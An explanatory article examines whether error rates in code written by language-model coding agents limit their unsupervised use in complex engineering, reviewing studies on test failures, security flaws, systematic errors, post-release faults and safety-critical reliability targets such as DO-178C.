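# Why error rates in code written by language models may limit unsupervised use in complex engineering

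## What is the argument, step by step?

Large language models are programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it, and code is among the kinds of text they produce best. Programmers first used them as a sort of autocomplete, but since 2025 many have turned to coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code, run commands and react to the results over many steps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said that its model wrote more than 80% of the code the company accepted into its own products in a recent month. Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced*, an explainer from mid-2026, repeats that figure but cautions that it comes from a firm with an interest in the story.

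In late 2026, a coding agent can take a written request and return a tested change, often for work that would take a skilled engineer a day or more. According to Gradient Institute, the strongest models solve about 95% of the 500 real problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test drawn from open-source software, up from about a third in mid-2024.

Some programmers doubt that this will make complex software cheap. They point out that agents make mistakes, that the mistakes accumulate as a project grows, and that people therefore have to check the work. If the checking is slow and grows with the amount of code, it cancels much of what the agents save. To judge the argument, we need to see where the checking happens by following a piece of code from the request to the people who use it.

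### From a request to a released change

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* uses the example of a request for a "like" button. Suppose an engineer working on a photo-sharing website types a sentence or two asking for a button under each photograph that adds one to a count.

The model only takes in text and puts out text. The harness is the ordinary software around it that gives it tools, context and rules for retrying or stopping. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the engineer's request with standing instructions, a list of tools and the agent's current folder, and sends them to the model as a prompt. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that searches the files for the code that displays a photograph. The harness runs the command, adds the output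 to the prompt and queries the model again. Each cycle is a step, and the loop ends when the model sends a message instead of a tool request.

A single request can take hundreds of steps. The prompt grows with each step, and when it nears the model's length limit, the harness replaces older material with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that instructions from early in a conversation can get lost this way.

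For the like button, the agent finds the right files, adds the button and makes room in the database for the count. Then it runs the test suite, a set of programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Perhaps an old test fails because the page has a new element. The agent reads the error, makes a correction and adds a test of its own, in which one simulated visitor presses the button and the count goes from 0 to 1. It runs the tests again, and they all pass.

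So far the change is separate from the codebase, all of the site's source code. To add it, the agent opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that awaits checking. GitHub's *Pull requests* explains that on GitHub, the main platform where programmers store and share code, a pull request shows the description of the change, its history, the results of automated checks and a comparison of the old and new lines. These checks can include the tests, a trial build of the program and a scan for security faults, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*.

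The next step is code review, in which someone other than the author reads the change and approves it or asks for alterations. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* lists an approving review and passing checks as common conditions for merging, which stays disabled until the change meets them. Google asks for more than one approval. Another engineer must confirm that the code is appropriate and does what its author claims, and an owner of that part of the codebase must agree that it belongs there. Merging then adds the change to the codebase. With the next release, the firm puts the new version on the machines that serve its users, and the button appears.

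Code that passes its test may still be wrong. Suppose the code for a like button reads the current count, adds one and writes the result back. If two visitors press the button at the same instant, both copies of the program can read 41 and write 42, so one like is lost. The agent's test passes every time because it uses only one visitor. A reviewer who knows this kind of fault might spot it in seconds. A lost like does little harm, but the same fault in a program that keeps bank balances can lose money.

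### The five premises

The argument circulates in pieces, and most of its proponents defend only some of them. Assembled, it has five premises.

**Premise 1: Generated code is wrong at a rate that matters.**

One reason to expect errors is that much of what an engineer knows isn't recorded in the code. *Why Software Automation Is Hard* (2026), by a programmer with nearly fifteen years' experience, gives examples such as a decision from an old meeting, or a module that everyone leaves alone because three attempts to change it went badly. An agent without this knowledge has to guess, because it would get nothing done if it asked about everything. The paper therefore argues that a useful agent will inevitably make some wrong assumptions, and it expresses doubt that the labs can simply train them away.

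People make mistakes too, as Zechner (2026) grants in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*. But Zechner, a developer who works on agent software, emphasizes volume, because someone writing by hand can add only so many faults in a day, while a group of agents has no such limit. Fiona Fung, a manager at Anthropic, has said that its engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as in 2025. Even if the error rate per line halved, that would mean about four times as many errors. Refuting the premise would therefore require showing that, on real work of the relevant kind, the total number of serious errors, not just the error rate, stays at or below what firms already tolerate from people.

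**Premise 2: Large systems need many dependent parts to be right together.**

A photo site with a broken like button still shows photos, but a payment system whose ledger and refund code assume different rounding rules will pay people the wrong amounts, even if each part looks fine by itself. The chance that all the parts are right falls as more of them depend on one another.

Zechner thinks agents make this worse. An agent has to search for the code relevant to its task, and the bigger the codebase, the less of that code it finds. So the agent writes a second version of something that already exists, the two versions diverge, and later agents build on both.

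The premise would be much weaker if errors stayed where they arose. Engineers have long tried to contain errors by dividing programs into modules with few connections between them. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that used software to enforce such divisions automatically. Over five months, the team's agents produced about a million lines of code, none written by hand. The best evidence against the premise would be a codebase of that size that agents had extended for years without making it harder to change. Lopopolo concedes that the team does not yet know how the architecture will hold up over years.

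**Premise 3: Many errors do not reveal themselves.**

Tomassetti argues in *AI Coding Feels Like Using an Unreliable Compiler* that plausible code is often worse than obviously wrong code, because obviously wrong code fails at once. The vanishing like is an example of plausible code. *Let's talk about LLMs*, an essay from April 2026, describes a more serious case. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used agents to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites, and had other agents review the work. The rebuild had security faults. Its builders had chosen which original tests to carry over by going through the list of features. The component that screens incoming requests therefore looked covered, but they had left out the test that it failed safely when a required part was missing.

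Two kinds of study could refute this premise. Researchers could plant known errors in agents' code and count how many the automated checks find. Or they could follow unreviewed releases and count the escaped errors, those that pass every check and reach users. The second kind would have to run for a long time, because researchers can't count an error until someone notices it.

**Premise 4: People must therefore check the output.**

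Even if the test suite misses errors, it does not follow that a person will find them, or that nothing else can. Cloudflare's rebuild apparently had some human review as well as agent review, and the faults still got through. Still, many practitioners think a person has to review the code. *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay from February 2026, holds that review of pull requests "cannot really be automated", though machines should do a first round. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for programmers, reports that one firm now requires a senior engineer to approve junior colleagues' AI-assisted changes.

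Lopopolo describes the opposite practice. At OpenAI, the agent reviews its own change, asks other agents for reviews and revises the change until they approve it. Engineers may read the pull request but do not have to. In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes leaving most of the code unread in a security-critical program that interprets typed commands and has been in production for months. But Stannard says that three properties make this possible and that most projects lack them, and stresses narrow, detailed assignments, quick feedback and verification that goes beyond testing. Comparing similar changes released with and without human approval would settle the matter. If the two groups did equal harm, the premise would be false for that kind of work.

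**Premise 5: Checking grows with output, so unit costs stop falling.**

Software firms hope for economies of scale, where the average cost per unit falls as they produce more. Tomassetti describes a "review cliff" as an obstacle to this. A short request that yields a short result takes minutes to check, but twenty lines of instructions can yield five thousand lines of code, and reading them becomes most of the work. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani says that AI yields about four times as much code but only a tenth more delivered value, and attributes the difference to review work.

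If every change takes the same time to review, the average human time per change falls until review accounts for nearly all of it, then levels off. The argument therefore depends on how long review takes, and Lopopolo gives reasons to think that this time can drop. When the team turned a reviewer's complaint into an automatic rule, the rule applied to all later code without further human attention. Engineers had been spending every Friday cleaning up after the agents, but background agents took over much of that work, proposing changes most of which a person could review in under a minute. The team merged about 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. With a million lines of code in total, that comes to some 2,300 lines per engineer per day, which is hard to reconcile with close reading. The premise would fail only if human checking time per change kept falling without a rise in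 escaped errors. Lopopolo's account provides evidence about checking time but gives no count of escaped errors.

### Three different conclusions

People draw at least three conclusions from these premises: that agents cannot do complex engineering at all, that they cannot do it unsupervised, and that they can do it but without large savings. Evidence against one often does not refute the others.

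The boldest claim is that agents cannot do complex engineering. Ruthenis (2025) comes close to it in *A Bear Case*, a set of predictions on the forum LessWrong, writing that "Software agents break down once the codebase becomes complex enough". The post contains only part of the argument, because Ruthenis blames the models' tendency to lose their way over long chains of reasoning and does not discuss error rates or the effort of reviewing code. The claim is also dated, since by February 2026 agents were extending OpenAI's million-line codebase without the predicted breakdown, though a program can be large without being especially complex.

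Zechner argues that agents need supervision. If a person makes the final check, Zechner accepts the use of agents for tasks that do not require an understanding of the whole system, tasks whose results the agents can measure themselves, and tools that nobody's life or income depends on. For everything else, Zechner advises engineers to write the architecture by hand and to let agents generate no more code per day than the engineers can review.

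Lopopolo's project offers evidence for the other side, since its agents often merge their own pull requests. That evidence is limited, though, because the product was an internal trial version with hundreds of users, people still validated the outcomes, and Lopopolo cautions against assuming that the method will work on other projects without a similar investment. OpenAI also sells the agent the project used. Despite its doubts, *Why Software Automation Is Hard* gives two more general reasons for optimism. Agents may eventually absorb a company's whole record of messages and decisions, and many agents working together may be able to rewrite a badly tangled program overnight, before the tangle does much damage.

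The claim about savings is the oldest of the three. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), the computer scientist Fred Brooks distinguished the accidental difficulties of programming, such as awkward tools, from the essential difficulty of working out precisely what the software should be. If a share *a* of all effort is spent on accidental difficulties, removing them entirely multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − *a*), so a tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least nine tenths. Brooks also suggested that five sixths of the time on a software task is spent on things other than coding. On that estimate, eliminating coding time would multiply output by only 1.2.

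*Let's talk about LLMs* applies this reasoning to agents and borrows an example from the chief executive of the software company Tailscale. An agent writes code in 3 minutes that used to take 30, but a colleague still takes five hours to review it. The total time drops by about 8%, from 330 minutes to 303.

Brooks's reasoning could hold even if premise 1 were false. If agents wrote flawless code, people would still have to decide what to build, so the savings might stay small. The weak point is the assumption that agents only write code. Gradient Institute describes them also interpreting requirements, writing tests and debugging, so they could do part of Brooks's five sixths. Lopopolo estimates that the OpenAI team built its product in about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. That is the tenfold gain Brooks thought no single development would deliver, although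 the team had no hand-written version to compare it with.

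## How often is code written by language models wrong?

The argument's first premise is that generated code is wrong often enough to matter, but there is no single error rate to test this against. Studies from 2025 and 2026 report rates from about 3% to more than 80%. They cover different models, but most of the spread comes from what the researchers counted as an error and which tasks they chose. Some counted programs that failed a test, while others counted security flaws, faults that needed fixing after release, or changes that a maintainer (someone who looks after an open-source project) would reject.

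### Code that fails its tests

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, gave six leading agents 450 programming tasks from real projects. A third of the tasks involved filling in missing functions, another third involved writing whole files, and the rest involved rebuilding a part of the project that averaged about 4,000 lines. The team then ran hidden tests, about 11 per task, to check whether the code did what the specification described. Five of the six agents failed about 10% of the tasks on the first attempt, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed 26.4%. On SWE-bench Verified, the strongest models fail to solve about 5% of the problems.

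Correct code can fail a test. OpenAI has warned that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change rather than to accept every correct solution. For unsupervised use, though, code that passes every test and still isn't good enough is more worrying.

### Code that passes its tests but could not be merged

In its *Research Update* of August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested an AI agent on 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and did not see the tests that the human authors had written. It passed those tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 percentage points.

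The researchers then read 15 of the agent's changes closely and found none that a project could merge as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and one of those four still did not do its job correctly. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and two had other weaknesses, such as brittle or wordy code. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring one of these four up to standard, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

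None of the four test-passing changes could be merged, but four is a very small sample. If half of all such changes were fit to merge, four rejections in a row would still happen one time in sixteen. METR's own staff judged the changes, not the projects' maintainers. Most of the staff's complaints were about tests, documentation and style, which large, mature projects insist on and many others do not.

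METR (2026) ran a better version of the comparison in March. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests for 95 of the SWE-bench Verified issues. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, which shows how much these verdicts depend on the reviewer.

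To allow for this, METR divided the agents' approval rates by the human rate of 68%. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points lower than the agents' pass rates on the automated tests. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The tests seem to reject valid changes only rarely. When the maintainers reviewed a small sample of changes that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues.

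The second study used much easier tasks than the first, so the rise from zero to a half between them is weak evidence of progress. Its human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the first study. Better evidence comes from comparing the five models in the second study, which were released between mid-2024 and late 2025. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of fully acceptable work barely rose, but many changes that would have failed the tests now passed and were faulted only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. The agents had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the change after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the remaining faults.

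Neither study included a model from 2026. The closest evidence is from FrontierCode, a benchmark that the company Cognition published in June 2026. More than 20 maintainers from 36 projects turned their own standards into grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the hardest subset, at 13.4%, according to Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents. More importantly, the score covers only the hardest tasks, so it does not imply that maintainers would reject 87% of a 2026 model's ordinary work.

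At least one maintainer reports the opposite trend. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old software library. De Icaza writes that AI fixes went from "flat-out wrong" to roughly right within about a year. This is one person's impression of one project, but it is from November 2026 and de Icaza reads the code.

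Rejection rates for pull requests written by agents overstate how often the code is wrong, because maintainers also reject changes for other reasons. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a study by Abujadallah and colleagues in which projects rejected 46.41% of the fixes that agents proposed. That study found 14 kinds of reason for rejection, and some concerned whether the change was relevant. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) reports that Peralta and colleagues, using a separate sample, found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of rejections. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined contributions that maintainers had dismissed as low-quality AI output. Most maintainers gave no reason, and some of the reasons they did give amounted to "looks AI to me".

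### Security flaws

Wu's team also ran a second set of hidden tests, which replayed a known attack against each finished program. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and withstood the attack in 25.1% of tasks. The other five did so in 16.4% to 24.7% of tasks.

A program can work and still be unsafe. In one example, Kimi-K3 had to write a component that imports data from uploaded archives. It wrote 207 lines, built 33 checks of its own, fixed a bug they exposed, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. It failed all four security tests because uploaded files could specify what kinds of objects the program would create, which an attacker can abuse. Two other agents used a safer loader for the same job and passed.

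The failure rate of 75% or more partly reflects how Wu and colleagues picked the tasks. They started from 150 real vulnerabilities, where existing code had already gone wrong, and favored the harder ones. The original programmers would therefore score about zero on this benchmark. The researchers also left security out of the instructions. When they added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose by only about one percentage point.

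The agents did best where security is part of careful programming. For flaws in memory handling, 34.3% of attempts were both working and secure. They did worst where security depends on an unwritten policy, such as which data a reply may reveal, with only 0.7% of attempts both working and secure. This fits the earlier point that agents have to guess at what an organization knows but has not recorded.

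Other studies give very different rates. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports flaws in an average of 55.8% of outputs from seven models, mostly older or smaller ones, each given 500 prompts. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a figure of 45% from Wessling, who works for Veracode, a company that sells security testing and so benefits from a high number. The same paper cites a scan by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 files in public projects whose authors credited an AI tool. The scan found at least one detectable flaw in 12.1% of the files, with the highest rate in Python.

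*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports the lowest figure. Kraishan searched the lines added by pull requests for eight kinds of risky pattern, such as a password written directly into the code, and found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code was an exception at 9.5%, but its typical pull request was also nearly ten times as long as a human one.

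These numbers are less contradictory than they look, because researchers who choose tasks in which a security mistake is easy to make will find many mistakes, while most ordinary changes don't touch anything sensitive. The low figures come from searching for patterns, which misses any flaw that depends on how the rest of the program works. To estimate its own risk, a firm would need to know how much of its work resembles Wu's tasks, which it can't learn from any of these studies.

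### Why the same errors recur

A model's error rate matters less if its errors are random slips, which it makes in one attempt but not the next. If a model fails half the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that five attempts all fail is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so a team could generate five versions and keep one that passes. Systematic errors recur whenever the same conditions arise, so repeated attempts are less likely to avoid them.

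Many errors seem to be systematic. *PROBE* (2026) describes a large collection of model-written solutions to programming-contest problems. Allowing five attempts per problem instead of one typically raised the success rate by no more than 10 to 12 percentage points. If errors were purely random, a model that solved half the problems on the first attempt would solve 97% within five.

In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) used this collection, with some additions, to find out what goes wrong. They studied 86,726 faulty programs that seven models wrote in C, C++, Java and Rust. Of these, 52,669 did not compile, meaning the computer could not translate them into a form it can run. The other 34,057 compiled but crashed during testing. The researchers had a language model sort the errors into types, after checking its accuracy on 600 programs that experts had labeled.

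A few kinds of mistake account for most of the errors. In C++, more than half of the compilation errors came from a missing import, where the program uses a library without loading it. In Java and Rust, the most common fault was a type mismatch, such as treating a very large integer as an ordinary number. The most common cause of crashes in C, C++ and Java was trying to read past the end of a list. On harder problems, larger shares of the crashes came from these boundary errors and from runaway recursion, where a function keeps calling itself until the program runs out of memory for the calls.

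The mix of errors also differs between models in ways that random slips would not explain. Gemini 2.0 Flash left out an import 532 times in C++, which made up 93% of its compilation errors in that language, while GPT-oss:120b did so once. A version of Qwen2.5 specialized for code made fewer than half as many C++ compilation errors as the general version, but in much the same proportions. Nogueira and colleagues attribute these patterns to the models' training data and the rules of each language.

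About 44% of crashes in Rust came from numeric overflow, where a result is too large for the space reserved for it, compared with around 5% in C, C++ and Java. Rust stops the program when a number overflows during testing, while the other three languages usually carry on with the wrong value, so the same mistake can crash a Rust program but go unnoticed in the others. The higher share therefore does not necessarily mean that the models were worse at arithmetic in Rust.

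The Coimbra study can't be used to estimate how often models are wrong, because it includes only programs that failed. The researchers also left out programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, which are the most likely to escape notice. The models they tested were older or smaller than today's best and could not run a compiler while writing code, whereas an agent in 2026 would see a missing import within seconds. The study is good evidence that errors fall into patterns, but its results are a weak guide to how reliable current agents are.

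The newer agents' failures follow patterns too, though. No agent in Wu's study wrote working, secure code for 252 of the 450 tasks, or 56%. If their failures had been independent, only about 34% of the tasks would have gone unsolved, even if all six agents had succeeded only as often as the worst of them. All six solved the same 19 tasks, where independence would predict fewer than one. The agents clearly share some weaknesses. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, saw something similar on a small scale. Of 17 types of flaw in scripts from three chatbots, 14 appeared in the work of at least two.

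Unsafe code already in a project is one source of systematic error in the code that agents add. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. The tasks in each pair were identical, except that similar code elsewhere in the project was safe in one and unsafe in the other. On average, the agents' rate of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%.

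When the researchers asked three of the agents to explain their flawed solutions, the agents said in about three quarters of their answers that they had followed similar flawed code. A warning not to copy bugs narrowed the gap for every agent but did not close it. Like Wu's team, Sun and colleagues chose places with known vulnerabilities, so their percentages do not apply to code in general. The comparison within each pair is still convincing, because nothing else changed.

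Systematic errors make a second attempt, or a review by a similar model, less useful, since either may repeat or miss the same error. Using a different model helps somewhat. The best of Wu's six agents solved 113 tasks, while 198 were solved by at least one of the six. Systematic errors are also easier to target, because once engineers know about one, they can write an automatic check for it, as Lopopolo's team at OpenAI did with reviewers' complaints.

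### Faults found after release, and how people compare

People write faulty code too, and the usual measure is defects per thousand lines. Steve McConnell's textbook *Code Complete* (2004) gives an industry average of about 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines of delivered code. McConnell cites a division of Microsoft that found 10 to 20 defects per thousand lines during its own testing and had 0.5 per thousand in the released product. Even at one company, then, the human error rate can differ by a factor of 20 or more depending on when someone counts the defects.

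Equivalent figures for agents are hard to find, and recent studies instead compare pull requests by agents with those by humans. Three from 2026 use AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents in open-source projects.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed merged changes for 30 days and looked for later fixes to the same files. Human annotators and a language model then judged whether each fix repaired the earlier change. Within the same projects, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39. Kraishan looked for reverts, which are commits that undo earlier work, over 90 days. Codex had about half the human odds of a revert, Devin had higher odds than people, and the other three agents had odds close to the human level. Kraishan counted any revert-style commit to the file that a pull request changed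 most, so some of these commits may have undone somebody else's work.

In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by AI agents with 2,275 by people, all in Python projects. They searched for later commits that mention a bug or a fix, then used software to trace the repaired lines back to the change that introduced them. Agents did as well as people or slightly better. But in an earlier evaluation by other researchers, only 39% of the changes this software identified were at fault, and so many false matches could hide a real difference between agents and people.

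| Study | What counts as a fault | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Verified fix within 30 days | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| Kraishan | Revert within 90 days | 6.1% (Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) | 11.5% |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Later bug traced to the change | Similar or slightly lower | Similar or slightly higher |

Takerngsaksiri's team has the most convincing definition of a fault, because people checked it, but the team studied only 74 agent changes and 95 human ones. Together, the studies suggest that merged work by 2025 agents was about as faulty as human work, or moderately worse. They do not support the claim that it was many times worse, at least in popular open-source projects.

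Even this conclusion is uncertain, because agents and people did different work. Mazloomzadeh's team found that developers mostly gave agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, such as documentation and updates to outside libraries. If agents make as many errors as people on easier tasks, they might make more than people on tasks of equal difficulty.

The counts also depend on who looks for faults, and when. Takerngsaksiri's team cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review. Mistakes that a reviewer would have caught in a human change may therefore turn up after the merge in an agent's, which would make agents look worse than they are. On the other hand, the counts leave out faults that nobody has noticed, whoever wrote the code.

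These are all rates per change, so Zechner's point about volume still applies. Suppose a team that used to merge 100 hand-written pull requests a month now merges 200 written by agents. At the rates in Takerngsaksiri's study, the number that need a fix within 30 days would more than triple, from about 2.3 a month to 7.4, although the rate per change would rise by little more than half.

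## How reliable must software in complex engineering be?

Whether 7.4 faulty changes a month is too many depends on what the software does. A team can tolerate more errors if each failure does little harm, someone notices it soon, and the team can undo the damage.

### What a failure costs

A prototype can fail often, because its users are usually the people who built it and can try again. A web shop can lose customers if its checkout breaks, but the staff see orders stop within minutes and can usually restore the previous version. A payment system must be more reliable, because a rounding mismatch could go unnoticed for weeks, and correcting thousands of payments afterwards is expensive. In flight control, the pilots may notice a fault within a second and still have no time to recover.

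If software fails once in 10,000 uses, a shop with 20,000 orders a day would lose two orders a day. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, so if flight control software failed fatally at the same rate per flight, about ten aircraft would crash every day. Even in aviation, though, regulators accept some known faults. *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration cleared a navigation problem in Boeing's 737 MAX 10 because pilots remain in control when it occurs.

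Errors cost more to correct when they are found late. Berry's *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software* reproduces a NASA summary of nine sets of estimates for mistakes in a project's requirements. In the median estimate, correcting such a mistake costs ten times as much during coding as at the start, and about 50 times as much during testing. The estimates for testing range from 37 to 1,000 times, and a later study found a factor of less than 7, so the exact multiple is unreliable. The estimates also predate coding agents. Berry expects agents to raise the cost of late corrections, because people would have to study code that none of them wrote, but says this hypothesis still needs testing. An agent that repairs faults in minutes might instead reduce the cost.

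A fault can also become harder to undo with time. In July 2026, Microsoft put a faulty update on the servers that connect users to Outlook and other services, and for more than three months it did no visible harm. On November 12, planned maintenance reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service moved to the same servers, and North America's busiest hours began. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the servers could normally have handled this combination, but the defect made them stop responding. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the outage affected 74 countries. It lasted almost 24 hours. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) points out that the usual tools for reversing a bad change were useless because the change was months old. Microsoft said that AI agents were not involved.

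### Targets in safety-critical engineering

Where a failure can kill people, engineers work to numerical targets. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe require any failure that could destroy an aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, gives target failure probabilities of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours.

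Industrial plants use IEC 61508, an international standard with four "safety integrity levels". For equipment that works continuously, Level 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and Level 4 fewer than one per 100 million hours. Equipment that acts only on demand, such as a system that shuts down a reactor when the pressure gets too high, must fail less than once in 10 demands at Level 1 and less than once in 10,000 at Level 4. These limits cover the sensors, valves and electronics as well as the software.

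We can't compare these targets directly with the error rates in the previous section, which were shares of tasks or changes. A faulty change might cause a failure every minute or once in ten years, depending on how often the triggering input occurs. As Butler and Finelli explain, software does not wear out. Its failures look random only because its inputs look random, since a program gives either a right or a wrong answer for a given input and internal state.

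### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

If a shutdown program fails with probability *p* on each demand, and the demands are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* demands is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, an engineer needs to run enough tests that a program exactly at this limit would have at most a 1% chance of passing them all. So 0.9999ⁿ must be no more than 0.01, which means the program must complete at least ln(0.01)/ln(0.9999), or about 46,050, tests without a failure.

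At one second per test, a computer could run 46,000 tests in under 13 hours, so testing alone can support a fairly strict target for much ordinary software. But the tests have to be independent samples of what the program will meet in use, and someone has to establish the right answer for each. The like button's test could pass all 46,000 times without involving two visitors. Microsoft's testing had a similar gap. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that newer servers were more vulnerable than those in the test labs. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts whenever the program changes, and Lopopolo's team at OpenAI merged about ten changes a day.

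The number of tests needed is roughly 4.6/*p*, so a target ten times as strict takes ten times as many. Showing that fewer than one demand in a million fails takes 4.6 million tests. The program would have to run for 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years, without failing to show a rate below one failure in a billion hours.

Butler and Finelli make the same point with a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, it would run for 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but they thought testers could rarely afford more than ten. Computing is far cheaper now, and a million simulated copies would take little more than a year. But the simulation would have to match real flights closely enough to expose a fault that rare, and engineers would find it just as hard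 to show that it did.

Butler and Finelli also examine two shortcuts. One is to track how the failure rate drops as engineers remove bugs, then extend the trend. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. But a flight-control program handles at least ten inputs a second, so to keep the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight to one in a billion, the failure probability per input must be no more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. On the fitted trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

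The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two versions will fail together in about three runs in a trillion. At one run per second, the system would have roughly a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. If the failures are not independent, the chance could be as high as one in 100. Knight and Leveson tested whether failures are independent by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than independence predicts.

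The failures of Wu's six coding agents overlapped too, so a firm can't assume that versions from several agents would fail independently. A long test couldn't settle whether they do. Butler and Finelli calculate that if two versions fail together once in ten million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure.

This limit applies to the reliability engineers can demonstrate, whoever wrote the code. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood) likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". An agent might write flight software as reliable as any in service today, but testing could not prove it. Engineers can instead reason mathematically about the code. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes an Amazon technique that combines such reasoning with AI to find "one-in-a-million bugs".

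### Process evidence and AI-written code

Tests can't confirm the strictest targets, so safety standards also set requirements for how developers work. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets no failure rate for software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the explanation that existing prediction methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at Level 4, but notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

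DO-178C sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have. Developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, and 26 at Level D, where the effect would be minor. They must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. At Level A, the tests must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For 30 of the 71 objectives, someone other than the author, or a suitable tool, must do the checking.

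These objectives are the same whether a person or a model wrote the code. If a tool replaces a required step and nobody verifies its output, DO-178C also requires the developer to qualify the tool by producing evidence that it meets its own requirements. Engineers have qualified conventional code generators, which follow fixed rules, but qualifying a language model would be much harder because it can return different code for the same request. The practical alternative is to verify the model's code as thoroughly as a person's. A model can save time writing aircraft software, but the verification work remains unless other tools do it.

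*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the EU's aviation safety agency is also moving toward domain-specific requirements for AI, and that in Cologne developers have demonstrated AI systems for cockpits, safety and certification. An AI system in the cockpit poses a different problem from a conventional program that a model wrote, because engineers can examine the program before takeoff and it doesn't change during the flight.

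Evidence about how software was developed doesn't prove a one-in-a-billion failure rate either. Butler and Finelli note that experiments can compare development methods only at low or moderate levels of reliability. Confidence at the highest levels therefore depends partly on engineering judgment and the record of earlier systems, and code written by agents has little such record.

### Amazon's outages

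Most software falls under no safety standard, so firms decide for themselves how much checking to require. Amazon tightened its checks after incidents in December 2025 and March 2026, but it disputes much of what newspapers reported about AI's role in them.

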